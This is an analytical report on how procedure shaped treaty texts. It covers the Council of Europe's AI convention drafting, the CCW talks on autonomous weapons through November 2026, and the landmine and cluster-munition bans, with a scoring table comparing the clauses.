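From 2019 to 2021, a preparatory committee studied whether a treaty was feasible and what it should contain. The interview-based study *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that campaign groups, academics and companies could speak, submit text and join the working groups, but only member states had a formal vote. The committee recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving people a right to have a human review AI-assisted decisions by public bodies. Governments could easily accept this advice because it did not bind them. Respondents to a 2021 public consultation already disagreed about whether a treaty should regulate companies directly.

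A new committee took over in 2022 with a mandate to write the treaty. The Council's 46 member states could vote, while the United States, Canada and Japan took part without a vote. That September, the United States proposed a drafting group limited to potential parties.

Accounts of what followed differ. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that the committee decided in September to set up the group, limit it to potential parties and have it report to the plenary. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business body that attended as an observer, reported in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) that Canada and the United Kingdom supported the American proposal but the committee never formally approved it, and that the minutes then presented it as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites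 a press report in which anonymous sources said that the United States had pressured the secretariat.

In January 2023, six observer organizations asked the committee to let them join the drafting group or at least watch in silence, and four member states spoke in favour of closer observation. The ICC reports that the United Kingdom and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed, and the other delegations agreed. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) records a decision "not to revise" the earlier one. The United States had asked for closed drafting, but it could not have imposed it alone. Even if the September minutes were wrong, governments with a vote confirmed the arrangement in January.

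### What observers could still do

The committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, proposed a routine meant to keep observers involved:

1. Before each meeting of the drafting group, the plenary discusses the text, and observers may propose wording.
2. The drafting group revises the text in private.
3. Within a few days, everyone in the plenary receives the new draft with reasons for the changes.
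4. Observers comment again, in writing and at the next plenary.

A total of 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part in the work, and they were allowed to propose wording while it was still in dispute. But Hoxtell reports that the timetable left them little time to comment. Some groups repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure that delegates had noticed them.

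In February 2023, after leaks revealed particular governments' positions, the secretariat raised the classification of committee documents from "restricted" to "confidential". This made it harder for observers to consult their members about the drafts. The Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023) gives Schneider's justification that delegates need to be able to take positions without being quoted in public. At the same meeting the committee agreed to publish a revised version of its first draft, so the secrecy protected governments' positions more than the text.

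Officials told Hoxtell that campaigners' arguments influenced governments, particularly in the explanatory report that accompanies the treaty. Campaigners also won a requirement that the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law be assessed.

### Companies and national security from draft to draft

The zero draft of 2022 is hard to use as a baseline because people who saw it at the time disagreed about what it covered. The ICC's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022) reported that it applied to the private sector as well as to public bodies. Statewatch, which published the draft, wrote that it applied only to AI systems operated by the public sector. It also noted that several delegations had asked for the private sector to be covered, which suggests that the draft did not clearly do so already. If Statewatch is right, covering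 companies was a contested addition from the start, and the closed group did not remove them from a text that had included them.

The committee published a consolidated draft in July 2023. EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reports that just before this, campaign groups in the plenary wrote to the chair opposing any "blanket exemptions" for defence or national security. Fewer company representatives came to the plenaries after the draft appeared, and Hoxtell's interviews suggest that companies had realized the treaty would cause them little trouble.

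The second reading ended in December 2023 without agreement on the clauses covering private companies and national security. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that month listed three options for the first clause and four for the second.

| Clause | Strictest option, December 2023 | A weaker option, December 2023 | Finished text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | the convention "shall apply" to any AI activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | it "shall apply" to public bodies and those acting for them; for companies, each party "undertakes to take appropriate steps" | each party "shall apply" it to public bodies and companies acting for them, and must "address risks and impacts" from other companies |
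| National security | a party "may restrict" the convention for activities "necessary to protect essential national security interests" | the convention "shall not limit" measures that a party "determines are necessary" | parties "are not required to apply" it to activities that protect their national security interests |

The clause on companies changed twice more in the last weeks. The best account is *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* by Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir (2024), an Icelandic member of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly who followed the plenaries on its behalf. The version sent out before the final plenary in March 2024 added options under which the treaty would have covered companies unless a state excluded them by declaration. The drafting group then replaced these options with the final clause, which requires each party to declare whether it will apply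 the treaty's main chapters to companies or deal with them "by taking other appropriate measures".

The final clause does not make full coverage the default, but it is slightly stronger than a free choice, because a state that picks "other appropriate measures" must take some and report on them. On the scoring sheet, the strictest December option gets 2 points for wording, 1 for precision and 2 for scope. The final clause also gets 2 for wording, but it gets 0 for precision because almost any policy could count as appropriate, and 0 for scope because each party decides for itself whether the main rules apply. The reporting duty, which governments added as part of the compromise, adds 1 point for monitoring.

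The security clause weakened less obviously. Three of the four December options exempted security activities only "if" states conducted them in line with international law. The final text exempts them "with the understanding that" states do so. If a condition is not met, the exemption no longer applies, but it is much less clear what happens when an understanding proves false. The final text also drops the word "essential", which limited the security interests in the same three options. Hoxtell counts the reference to international law and democratic institutions as a victory for campaigners, but one of the December options already contained it in the stronger conditional form. The states that wanted the weakest option did not get it either, since the final text does not let a party determine for itself what is necessary. The score for scope falls from 1 to 0 because the clause now excludes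 a large field.

The treaty excludes national defence entirely, but the drafting group probably made little difference to that, because the Council of Europe's founding statute already excludes it.

Several less prominent provisions also lost ground between December 2023 and March 2024:

- Each party was to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban" on AI uses incompatible with human rights. It now has only to "assess the need" for one.
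- An article on protecting whistleblowers disappeared, leaving a mention in the explanatory report.
- An article on preserving health and the environment shrank to references in the preamble and in the article on public consultation.
- A reference to the importance of human review disappeared from the article on procedural safeguards.

Most of this wording was in square brackets in December, but not the duty to preserve health or the reference to human review. Even these two were not firmly agreed, because governments had reserved the right to reconsider every provision.

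### The case that exclusion weakened the text

Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes argued on Verfassungsblog in January 2023 that closed drafting departed from the committee's terms of reference and from the open preparatory work. They thought the Council had taken the cybercrime convention as a precedent when it should have followed the revision of its data protection convention. They also noticed that many governments were now sending officials from economic ministries instead of human rights experts, because the EU was writing its AI Act, a law for its internal market.

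Around the time of the final plenary in March 2024, critics concentrated on the wording. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions complained of phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", and the EU's data protection supervisor called the provisions very general and largely declarative. Jan Kleijssen, who had overseen the early work as a Council of Europe director, agreed with critics of the move away from the planned role for outsiders. These complaints about a weak text and a closed procedure do not show that the procedure weakened the text.

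Ævarsdóttir's account comes closer because it describes how one clause came about. The drafting group settled the treaty's scope at the very end and submitted it to the plenary "with no time for meaningful analysis and debate". The chair's routine was supposed to give observers a round of comments on every new draft, but it failed on the clause they cared about most.

### The price of American participation

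Defenders of the outcome can reply that the clause on companies was needed to keep the United States and its allies in the treaty, and that these countries would have demanded the same in open negotiations. The Americans said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. Congress had not decided how to regulate companies, and the Biden administration could do little beyond directing federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The United States had no vote, but it could refuse to sign, and European governments wanted a treaty with global reach.

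The last two months of the talks offer a rough test of this reply, because by then the dispute was public. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the January plenary ended in stalemate, with the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatening not to sign if the treaty covered companies. Hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter against exempting companies, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. An American software industry association wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken on January 24 to "strongly recommend against" binding standards for private industry (SIIA, 2024). The United States did not change its position, and observers in the drafting group would probably not have changed it either.

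The reply is less convincing about the Europeans, who gave way. EU officials had argued that the treaty should cover companies by default and let countries opt out. But the European Commission and many EU governments cared more about attracting signatories than about an ambitious text, and the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. They made their final concession behind closed doors. Campaigners in the room could have made it more embarrassing, but nothing suggests that the Europeans would have given up the American signature to avoid embarrassment.

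In a letter to Blinken, campaigners had also argued that the United States should take an exception for itself instead of asking "every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards". An opt-out would have allowed this. Hoxtell explains that the Americans preferred the other model because it let them sign without openly exempting their companies from a human rights treaty.

The national security clause does not fit the reply at all. According to Hoxtell's interviews, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The EU and other states refused. During the talks on the AI Act, EU governments had insisted on keeping national security outside EU law, so the Commission had no mandate to include it in the convention. The United States and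 the campaigners were thus both on the losing side. The evidence for the American position comes from only a handful of interviews, but the AI Act also exempts national security, which is consistent with the limits on the Commission's mandate. An observer at the talks in Strasbourg could hardly have changed instructions that governments had agreed in Brussels.

The drafts are not enough to settle the argument about exclusion, partly because they don't show which states were behind each option. The drafting group also existed from the start of detailed negotiations, so states never negotiated a version of either clause line by line with observers present. The cybercrime convention allows a better comparison because its drafters began publishing halfway through. For the AI convention, the nearest substitute is the preparatory committee's advice, which was never a negotiated text.

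The critics' strongest remaining evidence is that the smaller provisions, on bans, whistleblowers and health, disappeared or shrank in the same three months. The dispute about companies does not by itself explain this. Observers had supported several of these duties, and no government is on record as making their removal a condition of signing. Governments may have cut them because they were in a hurry, or because a delegation raised a private objection that would have been harder to make with an audience present.

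### The target date of May 2024

Governments originally meant to finish negotiating in the autumn of 2023, but the EU was not ready. In August 2022 the Commission asked EU members to hold back from the talks, and it received a negotiating mandate only that November. Serious negotiations began in the spring of 2023. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that by June the committee had cancelled the September meeting that was supposed to approve the text. The committee now planned to finish by March or April 2024, and ministers would adopt the treaty in May or June. This brought the treaty's timetable into line with the AI Act's.

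The end date for the negotiations moved when the EU needed more time to settle its own law, but not after the stalemate in January 2024, when more time would have helped observers. The committee held its last plenary in mid-March, and ministers adopted the convention on May 17.

Ævarsdóttir doubted that the rush to finish had made the treaty better. The clause on companies supports that doubt, since a wide disagreement ended in vague wording, as one would expect near a deadline. But the Americans had held the same position throughout the talks, and Congress would not have passed a law in a few more months. The deadline more plausibly explains why nobody outside the drafting group could examine the compromise than why governments made it.

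Extending the talks into 2025 would also have risked losing the United States as a signatory. It signed in September 2024, four months before the Biden administration left office.

### The Parliamentary Assembly's late opinion

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, gives an opinion on draft conventions before ministers adopt them. It received the draft AI convention on March 20, 2024, and had to respond at its April session under an urgent procedure. Ævarsdóttir's report for its legal affairs committee, dated April 16, proposed eleven changes.

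The most important proposal would have replaced the security exemption with wording based on the strictest December option. A party could have restricted the treaty only where "necessary", and the same test would have applied to defence. Ævarsdóttir pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights already covers security measures and some military activities, so a complete exemption for AI was hard to justify. Other proposals would have restored the articles on whistleblowers and health and the stronger duty on bans.

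The report proposed no amendment to the clause on companies, though it criticized only the security clause at greater length. Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen a compromise among so many states. The committee instead wanted the Assembly to call on the Council's members to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratified it.

Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with both exemptions in place. According to the Council of Europe's summary, the convention does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to national security. The Assembly had more influence on the cybercrime convention in 2001, because the experts were still revising the draft and adopted some of its ideas. By April 2024 the governments had finished negotiating the AI convention, and any substantial change could have led one of them not to sign.

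### Who has joined

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty on Overheid.nl, lists 21 signatories and one ratification as of late October 2026. The only ratification is the EU's, on May 15, 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three of the 15 Council members that have signed must still ratify, along with at least one other signatory.

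All five states that had threatened to stay out of the convention over its coverage of private companies have signed it. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed in September 2024, and Canada and Japan in February 2025. None has ratified it, so the concession on companies has brought signatures but no binding commitments so far. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The EU, which held out for the security exemption, is the only signatory to have ratified.

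Three signatories have declared how they will treat companies. Norway will apply the main chapters to them in full, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine, a Council member, has chosen "other appropriate measures", though it is not among the states reported to have demanded flexibility.

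## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, so it does not cover weapons that choose their own targets. States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva. In November 2026 most of the parties were willing to start negotiating binding rules. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

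### A veto over the agenda

The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Rules on autonomous weapons would need a sixth. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Neither the group's 2021 mandate nor its 2023 mandate told it to negotiate. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as United Nations (2022) records. In 2023 they asked for something closer to a treaty, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls "a carefully crafted formula".

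As in the chemical weapons talks, any state can block a text. In the CCW it can also stop a meeting from starting, because the parties adopt the agenda, rules of procedure and timetable by consensus too. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, points out that many international bodies let a majority settle procedural disputes but the CCW does not. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who writes that consensus there "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement".

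A state can block talks more easily by objecting to procedure than by objecting to a treaty's text, because it can argue about matters such as speaking slots without having to explain what is wrong with the treaty. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that reports on the meetings, lists earlier examples in which states refused to confirm the rules of procedure, kept observers out or insisted on meeting informally.

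### What the experts had drafted

The expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who gave it a rolling text in 2024. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. The draft would bar states from using systems that cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because nobody can anticipate and limit their effects. States could use other systems, but only with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

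The draft had only one phrase left in square brackets, which mark disputed text, but it was weaker than that suggests. The prohibitions mostly restate law that already applies to every weapon. Under the newer provisions, states "should" take measures such as limiting the area and duration of an operation, ensuring they can switch a system off, and testing it in realistic simulations. These measures earn no points for wording on the scoring sheet because they use "should".

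Early in the group's last year, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week at the March 2026 session, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization.

### The last hours of September 4

In den Bosch opened the group's final session by warning that the available time "has effectively run its course" (United Nations, 2026). The report was still unfinished on the last day, Friday, September 4. A machine-generated United Nations transcript shows him "stopping the clock", a fiction that extends a meeting's last day until the work is done, and calling delegates back at 7:30 p.m.

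*The Washington Post* later reported what happened on that last day, citing documents it had seen and three people familiar with the talks. 谭 (2026), relaying the story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, writes that the United States and Russia rewrote much of the text in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and campaign groups out of the room. Each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and small delegations could not keep up with the changes. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, writes that the rewriting took place in the final 15 hours.

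The newspaper's sources are anonymous, but delegates said similar things in public a week later. In United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complains of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations made at the last minute. Panama and France list what was missing. Their lists and the newspaper's account give this comparison:

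| Point | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | one phrase in brackets | agreed |
| Human control | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | control and human judgement, with less guidance on how to apply them |
| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | removed |
| Human role in targeting | a human assesses the legal effects of target selection | requirement for human review of AI-selected targets removed |
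| Predictable and reliable operation | not mentioned | removed, after a later draft had included it |
| System changes its own mission parameters | not significantly, unless a human intervenes | missing |
| Legal review of modified weapons | recommended | missing |

Participants in the chair's January consultations had asked for the wording on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will. A later draft included it, but it was removed on the last day. The rule on mission parameters was probably removed that night too, since Turkey was still explaining in the formal session before the evening meeting how it interpreted a paragraph that apparently contained the rule.

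In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result" because the group had agreed for the first time on what these weapons are and on the need for human control. The United States named the same two points as the main advances. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair explained that it covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a whole class of objects, but not one sent against a particular formation that soldiers have picked out.

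The negotiators deleted the safeguards when the talks closed to the public, but the closed format probably affected the speed of drafting more than the decision to delete. Ten lawyers can rewrite a text overnight, faster than a delegation of two or three can check it. American and Russian opposition was public knowledge. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported it on the same Friday. American policy had also changed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, several provisions of which resembled the deleted safeguards. A government that was rewriting such rules at home would hardly have accepted them in Geneva, even in a public session.

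### Observers and the blocked agenda

The report went to the CCW's review conference, which was due to meet for five days from November 16. A preparatory committee had endorsed the relevant part of the agenda in September. On November 12 and 13, however, Russia held up two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, and both ended without an agenda.

Russia's complaint was about observers, in particular the EU, which has attended since 1995 and regularly uses its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Russia set three conditions:

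- observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day;
- they would speak "in a non-politicised manner";
- if any party reported a breach, the whole segment would stop.

Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members argued that it would take powers from the conference president. The United Kingdom said that giving observers an end-of-day slot "implies that they have nothing to add". The United States also objected, although it shared Russia's dislike of a binding treaty.

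The conditions would have done little to keep the European Union from being heard, since all 27 of its members are parties and can speak for themselves. Campaign groups and the Red Cross can speak only as observers. They would have had to wait until governments had finished the day's discussion before commenting on proposals, and could have lost their chance to speak because of something another observer said.

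*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the opening day. It is hard to tell whether the dispute was a pretext. Russia had made the same demand at two meetings unrelated to autonomous weapons, which suggests that the EU was a real target. But time spent on other business also helped any state that wanted no negotiating mandate. The talks then went off camera, and by Friday delegates were editing the mandate on a screen in a closed meeting.

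### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, records how the wording changed:

| Time | Wording | What the change gave up |
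|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "negotiate" a binding protocol | – |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | nothing yet, but every key term was in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | most of the ambition to make new rules, now only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | a "protocol" | little, since nobody knew what a framework protocol was |
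| Later that night | an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" | the assurance that the whole text would bind |
| Later still | the same mixture, without the presumption | the default in favour of a protocol |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | any mention of binding force |
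| By 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | the promise to negotiate, and the promise that the text would prohibit anything |

Russia reportedly objected at the end to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase nearly matches the convention's own full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Such a claim is useful whether or not it is true, because other delegates cannot argue with ministry officials who are not in the room.

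The last change attracted the most attention but may not have mattered most, because "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. The General Assembly used the same verb in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN cybercrime convention. But that mandate called for a "convention", so everyone knew that the result was meant to be binding. The larger loss in Geneva came a few hours earlier, when "protocol" became "instrument", which removed the presumption that the result would be binding. A state that wants binding rules must now argue for them at the end of the drafting and, because decisions require consensus, persuade every opponent.

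The outcome looks better than the previous mandates. It keeps the verb used in 2021, but the object of that verb has changed from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" and now to an instrument. Jurist reports that the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Løvold's article is the only detailed account of the night, and it comes from an advocate who wanted a treaty. The drafts it quotes are specific enough to be credible, and they suggest that closing the meeting was not decisive. By Thursday evening, the states that opposed the mandate had already put alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" into the text. The states that wanted a treaty made most of the later concessions as they tried to find a version Russia and the United States would accept.

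### Ninety-eight states

Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A state that is open to talks might not vote for a treaty that the United States and Russia oppose, and some of the 98 may not belong to the CCW.

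Even if twelve of the 98 were not parties, the remaining 86 would still have made up two-thirds of the 128 parties. Under the voting rule of the UN cybercrime talks, which did not count abstentions, they would probably have obtained their negotiating mandate, but under consensus their majority had no formal weight.

Opposition also extended beyond two countries. Turkey had said on the last day of the September session that the group's work should not be the basis for a binding instrument. India wanted to continue deliberations and warned against stigmatizing new technology. The United States and Russia nevertheless did most to shape the final wording, according to Jurist and Løvold.

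### How governments defended their positions

Russia argues that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and sees no convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also says autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In September it asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions, technical subgroups and exchanges about national practice, because the group had not had enough time to work out how the existing rules apply.

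The American argument has some force as a case for careful drafting, but it does not explain why the mandate could not specify a protocol as the result. Experts who took until September 2026 to agree on what an autonomous weapon is may well need more time to say when an upgraded one requires a new legal review. A negotiating mandate would also have allowed careful drafting.

The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls it a "significant achievement" but accepts that it may fall short. Switzerland had wanted more, having supported launching negotiations in 2025. In September 2026 its delegation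 said that merely renewing the old mandate would not match the urgency of the issue. The new mandate goes beyond a renewal, but only slightly.

Critics compare the outcome with what most states had been ready to accept. The ICRC (2026) had asked the conference to launch negotiations on a protocol and afterwards regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots spoke of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said the consensus principle had produced "an empty agreement". Løvold concludes that states serious about the issue will have to negotiate in another forum.

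There is now a mandate to write a complete text, so "empty" is too strong. But the critics are right about who controls what happens to that text. Russia or the United States can block a protocol in the same way in 2028, and either can delay the drafting before then by contesting an agenda.

### Whom the deadline helped

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. The expert group's mandate also ended that year, and the review conference, held only every five years, was an obvious occasion for a decision. Supporters used the date to recruit, and grew from 40 states to 70 and then to about 98 in eight months, after more than a decade of slow discussion. The deadline probably also helped the expert group produce its report, since the group would otherwise have had little reason to settle its definition in September.

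Once the bargaining over wording began, time pressure worked against the states that wanted a treaty. They needed a report in September and a mandate in November, or the CCW would have had no process on autonomous weapons. Russia had said it wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, but it was satisfied with a group that merely discussed the subject. It could therefore wait until 3:30 in the morning while the others looked for wording it would accept.

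The same imbalance helped defeat the biological weapons protocol in 2001. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, nobody gave Russia or the United States a reason to fear having no treaty. The supporters' best threat was to move the talks to another forum, but several states had already weakened that threat. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, cautioned against moving the talks, and South Korea and India warned against splitting them up.

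More time would not obviously have helped, however. The opponents objected to binding rules, and two more days would not have changed that. But extra time might have spared small delegations the rush in September and saved a few of the technical safeguards.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

States have moved negotiations out of the CCW before. In May 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any government that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign one. Delegates finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines attended as an observer and could speak. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, the other states refused, and it did not join the treaty.

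The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapon "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, although they can ask for more time to clear it. On the scoring sheet the ban earns 9 points out of 12:

- 2 for wording and 2 for precision;
- 1 for scope, because it leaves out anti-vehicle mines and lets parties keep a few mines for training;
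- 2 for monitoring, because the parties can send a fact-finding mission by majority vote;
- 1 for institutions;
- 1 for limits on opt-outs, because it forbids reservations but lets a party leave on six months' notice.

The same process led to a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. When a CCW review conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in November 2006, Norway invited willing states to Oslo, and 107 of them adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Campaigners again took part. This treaty made more allowance for absent powers by letting parties fight alongside allies that still use the weapon, a provision that mattered to NATO members.

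More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, and more than 110 joined the treaty on cluster munitions. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States joined neither. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they no longer wanted to give up a weapon that their neighbour used.

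The strong wording of these bans is therefore largely due to who attended. Governments came because they already wanted a prohibition, and those most likely to demand exceptions stayed away or lost the argument. The governments that wanted a prohibition also chose to admit campaigners, so although the campaigners' presence may have strengthened the text, it was partly a result of the delegates' views.

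States that stayed out would weaken a treaty on autonomous weapons more than they weakened the landmine ban. Many small armies used landmines, so a ban without the great powers still removed a large share of the danger. The states furthest ahead with autonomous weapons are among those most likely to stay out. A treaty among the others could still set a standard, give manufacturers in member states a clear rule and make it harder for allies to share the weapons. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare such a "parallel process".

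A second forum can also change the bargaining in the first. In 2011 the United States and other military powers backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states blocked it, mostly supporters of a stricter treaty already agreed outside the CCW. The states that wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons had the same veto in November 2026, but they had no treaty of their own to fall back on, so they accepted the weaker text.

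## What the cases show when set side by side

The negotiations differ in subject, decade and membership, so ranking their results can only suggest where procedure mattered. The table scores one disputed clause from each treaty on the six-item sheet, in this order: wording, precision, scope, monitoring, institutions and limits on opt-outs. "Observers" means companies and campaign groups, and the years run from the start of the talks to an agreed text.

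| Text and clause | Drafting body | Observers | First end date | Decision rule | Years | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban: the prohibition | states that wanted a ban | present, could speak | December 1997, met | two-thirds vote | 1 | 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 9 |
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | conference of 39 states | not in the room | end of 1992, met | consensus | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 8 |
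| Cartagena: grain shipments | all parties, through spokespersons | could follow the main sessions | end of 1998, missed | consensus | 3½ | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 8 |
| Data protection, 2018: ordinary data | specialists, then governments, then diplomats | present until 2016 | December 2014, missed | two-thirds vote possible | 8½ | 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 8 |
| Nagoya: checkpoints | all parties, then the host and a few delegations | outside the last talks | October 2010, met | consensus | 8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 7 |
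| UN cybercrime: safeguards | all UN members | could speak, but not in informal groups | February 2024, missed | consensus, then two-thirds vote | 3 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
| Budapest: safeguards | government experts | not in the room, but could read drafts from 2000 | end of 1999, missed | consensus in practice | 4 | 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 6 |
| AI convention: companies | group of potential parties | plenary only | autumn 2023, missed | members could vote | 2 | 2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
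| Biological weapons protocol | all parties | supplied papers | November 2001, missed | consensus | 6½ | no treaty | – |
| Autonomous weapons | all parties | could speak, but not in the last talks | 2026, for opening negotiations; weaker mandate instead | consensus | 13 so far | no treaty | – |

Several scores are open to argument:

- The chemical weapons clause gets 1 for wording because of one softened duty, although the duty to admit inspectors is a plain "shall".
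- The Cartagena Protocol gets 1 for monitoring because each party monitors itself and reports, and governments left the compliance procedure to a later meeting.
- The data protection convention gets 2 for monitoring because other parties evaluate each state, but security work can escape this, which lowers its total to 6.
- The Nagoya Protocol gets 1 for wording because countries take measures on checkpoints only "as appropriate", and 1 for scope because the position of natural compounds is unclear.
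- The UN cybercrime convention gets 1 for monitoring because a conference of the parties will review how states carry it out, though states have not agreed how that conference will work.

The first and fifth of these are the most doubtful. If the chemical weapons clause got 2 for wording, it would tie with the landmine ban at the top. If the UN cybercrime convention got 0 for monitoring, it would tie with the Budapest Convention at 6. These two one-point changes would remove the ranking's apparent support for openness, which rests on the landmine ban scoring higher than a treaty that diplomats wrote in private, and the more open cybercrime treaty scoring higher than the closed one. Only the AI convention's last place would be unaffected.

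### Four closer comparisons

The biosafety talks changed format between February 1999 and January 2000, while the states and most of the draft stayed the same. The score for the rules on grain shipments rose from 5 points to 8, and the scope of the text also improved. *Regulating biotech trade* (Falkner 2000) compares the scope of the two texts. The 1999 draft left out medicines for humans, organisms in transit or in contained use, and any organisms that the parties listed as safe. The final protocol leaves out only those medicines for humans that other international agreements address. Transit and contained use are exempt from the consent procedure but not from the protocol as a whole. Mayr had not proposed this change. Developing countries reopened the question in Montreal, and some observers saw this as a way to gain leverage on other points.

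The new format does not explain why the grain exporters became willing to settle. Pomerance (2013), who was responsible for US biosafety strategy through the Cartagena meeting, writes that the US government preferred failure there to the final proposal. By the following January, the exporters had failed to move the subject to the WTO and public opposition had grown. Hindsight may exaggerate the effect of the WTO dispute, since Falkner reports that it was unclear beforehand whether it would help or hinder the Montreal talks. The failed meeting had also helped make a later agreement possible. Joanna Depledge, writing in Global Policy, sees the same pattern in the climate talks that collapsed in The Hague in 2000 and recovered in Bonn a year later. The biosafety comparison thus supports the view that a fair format helps states agree on a text once they are willing to settle, but it gives little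 reason to think the format creates that willingness.

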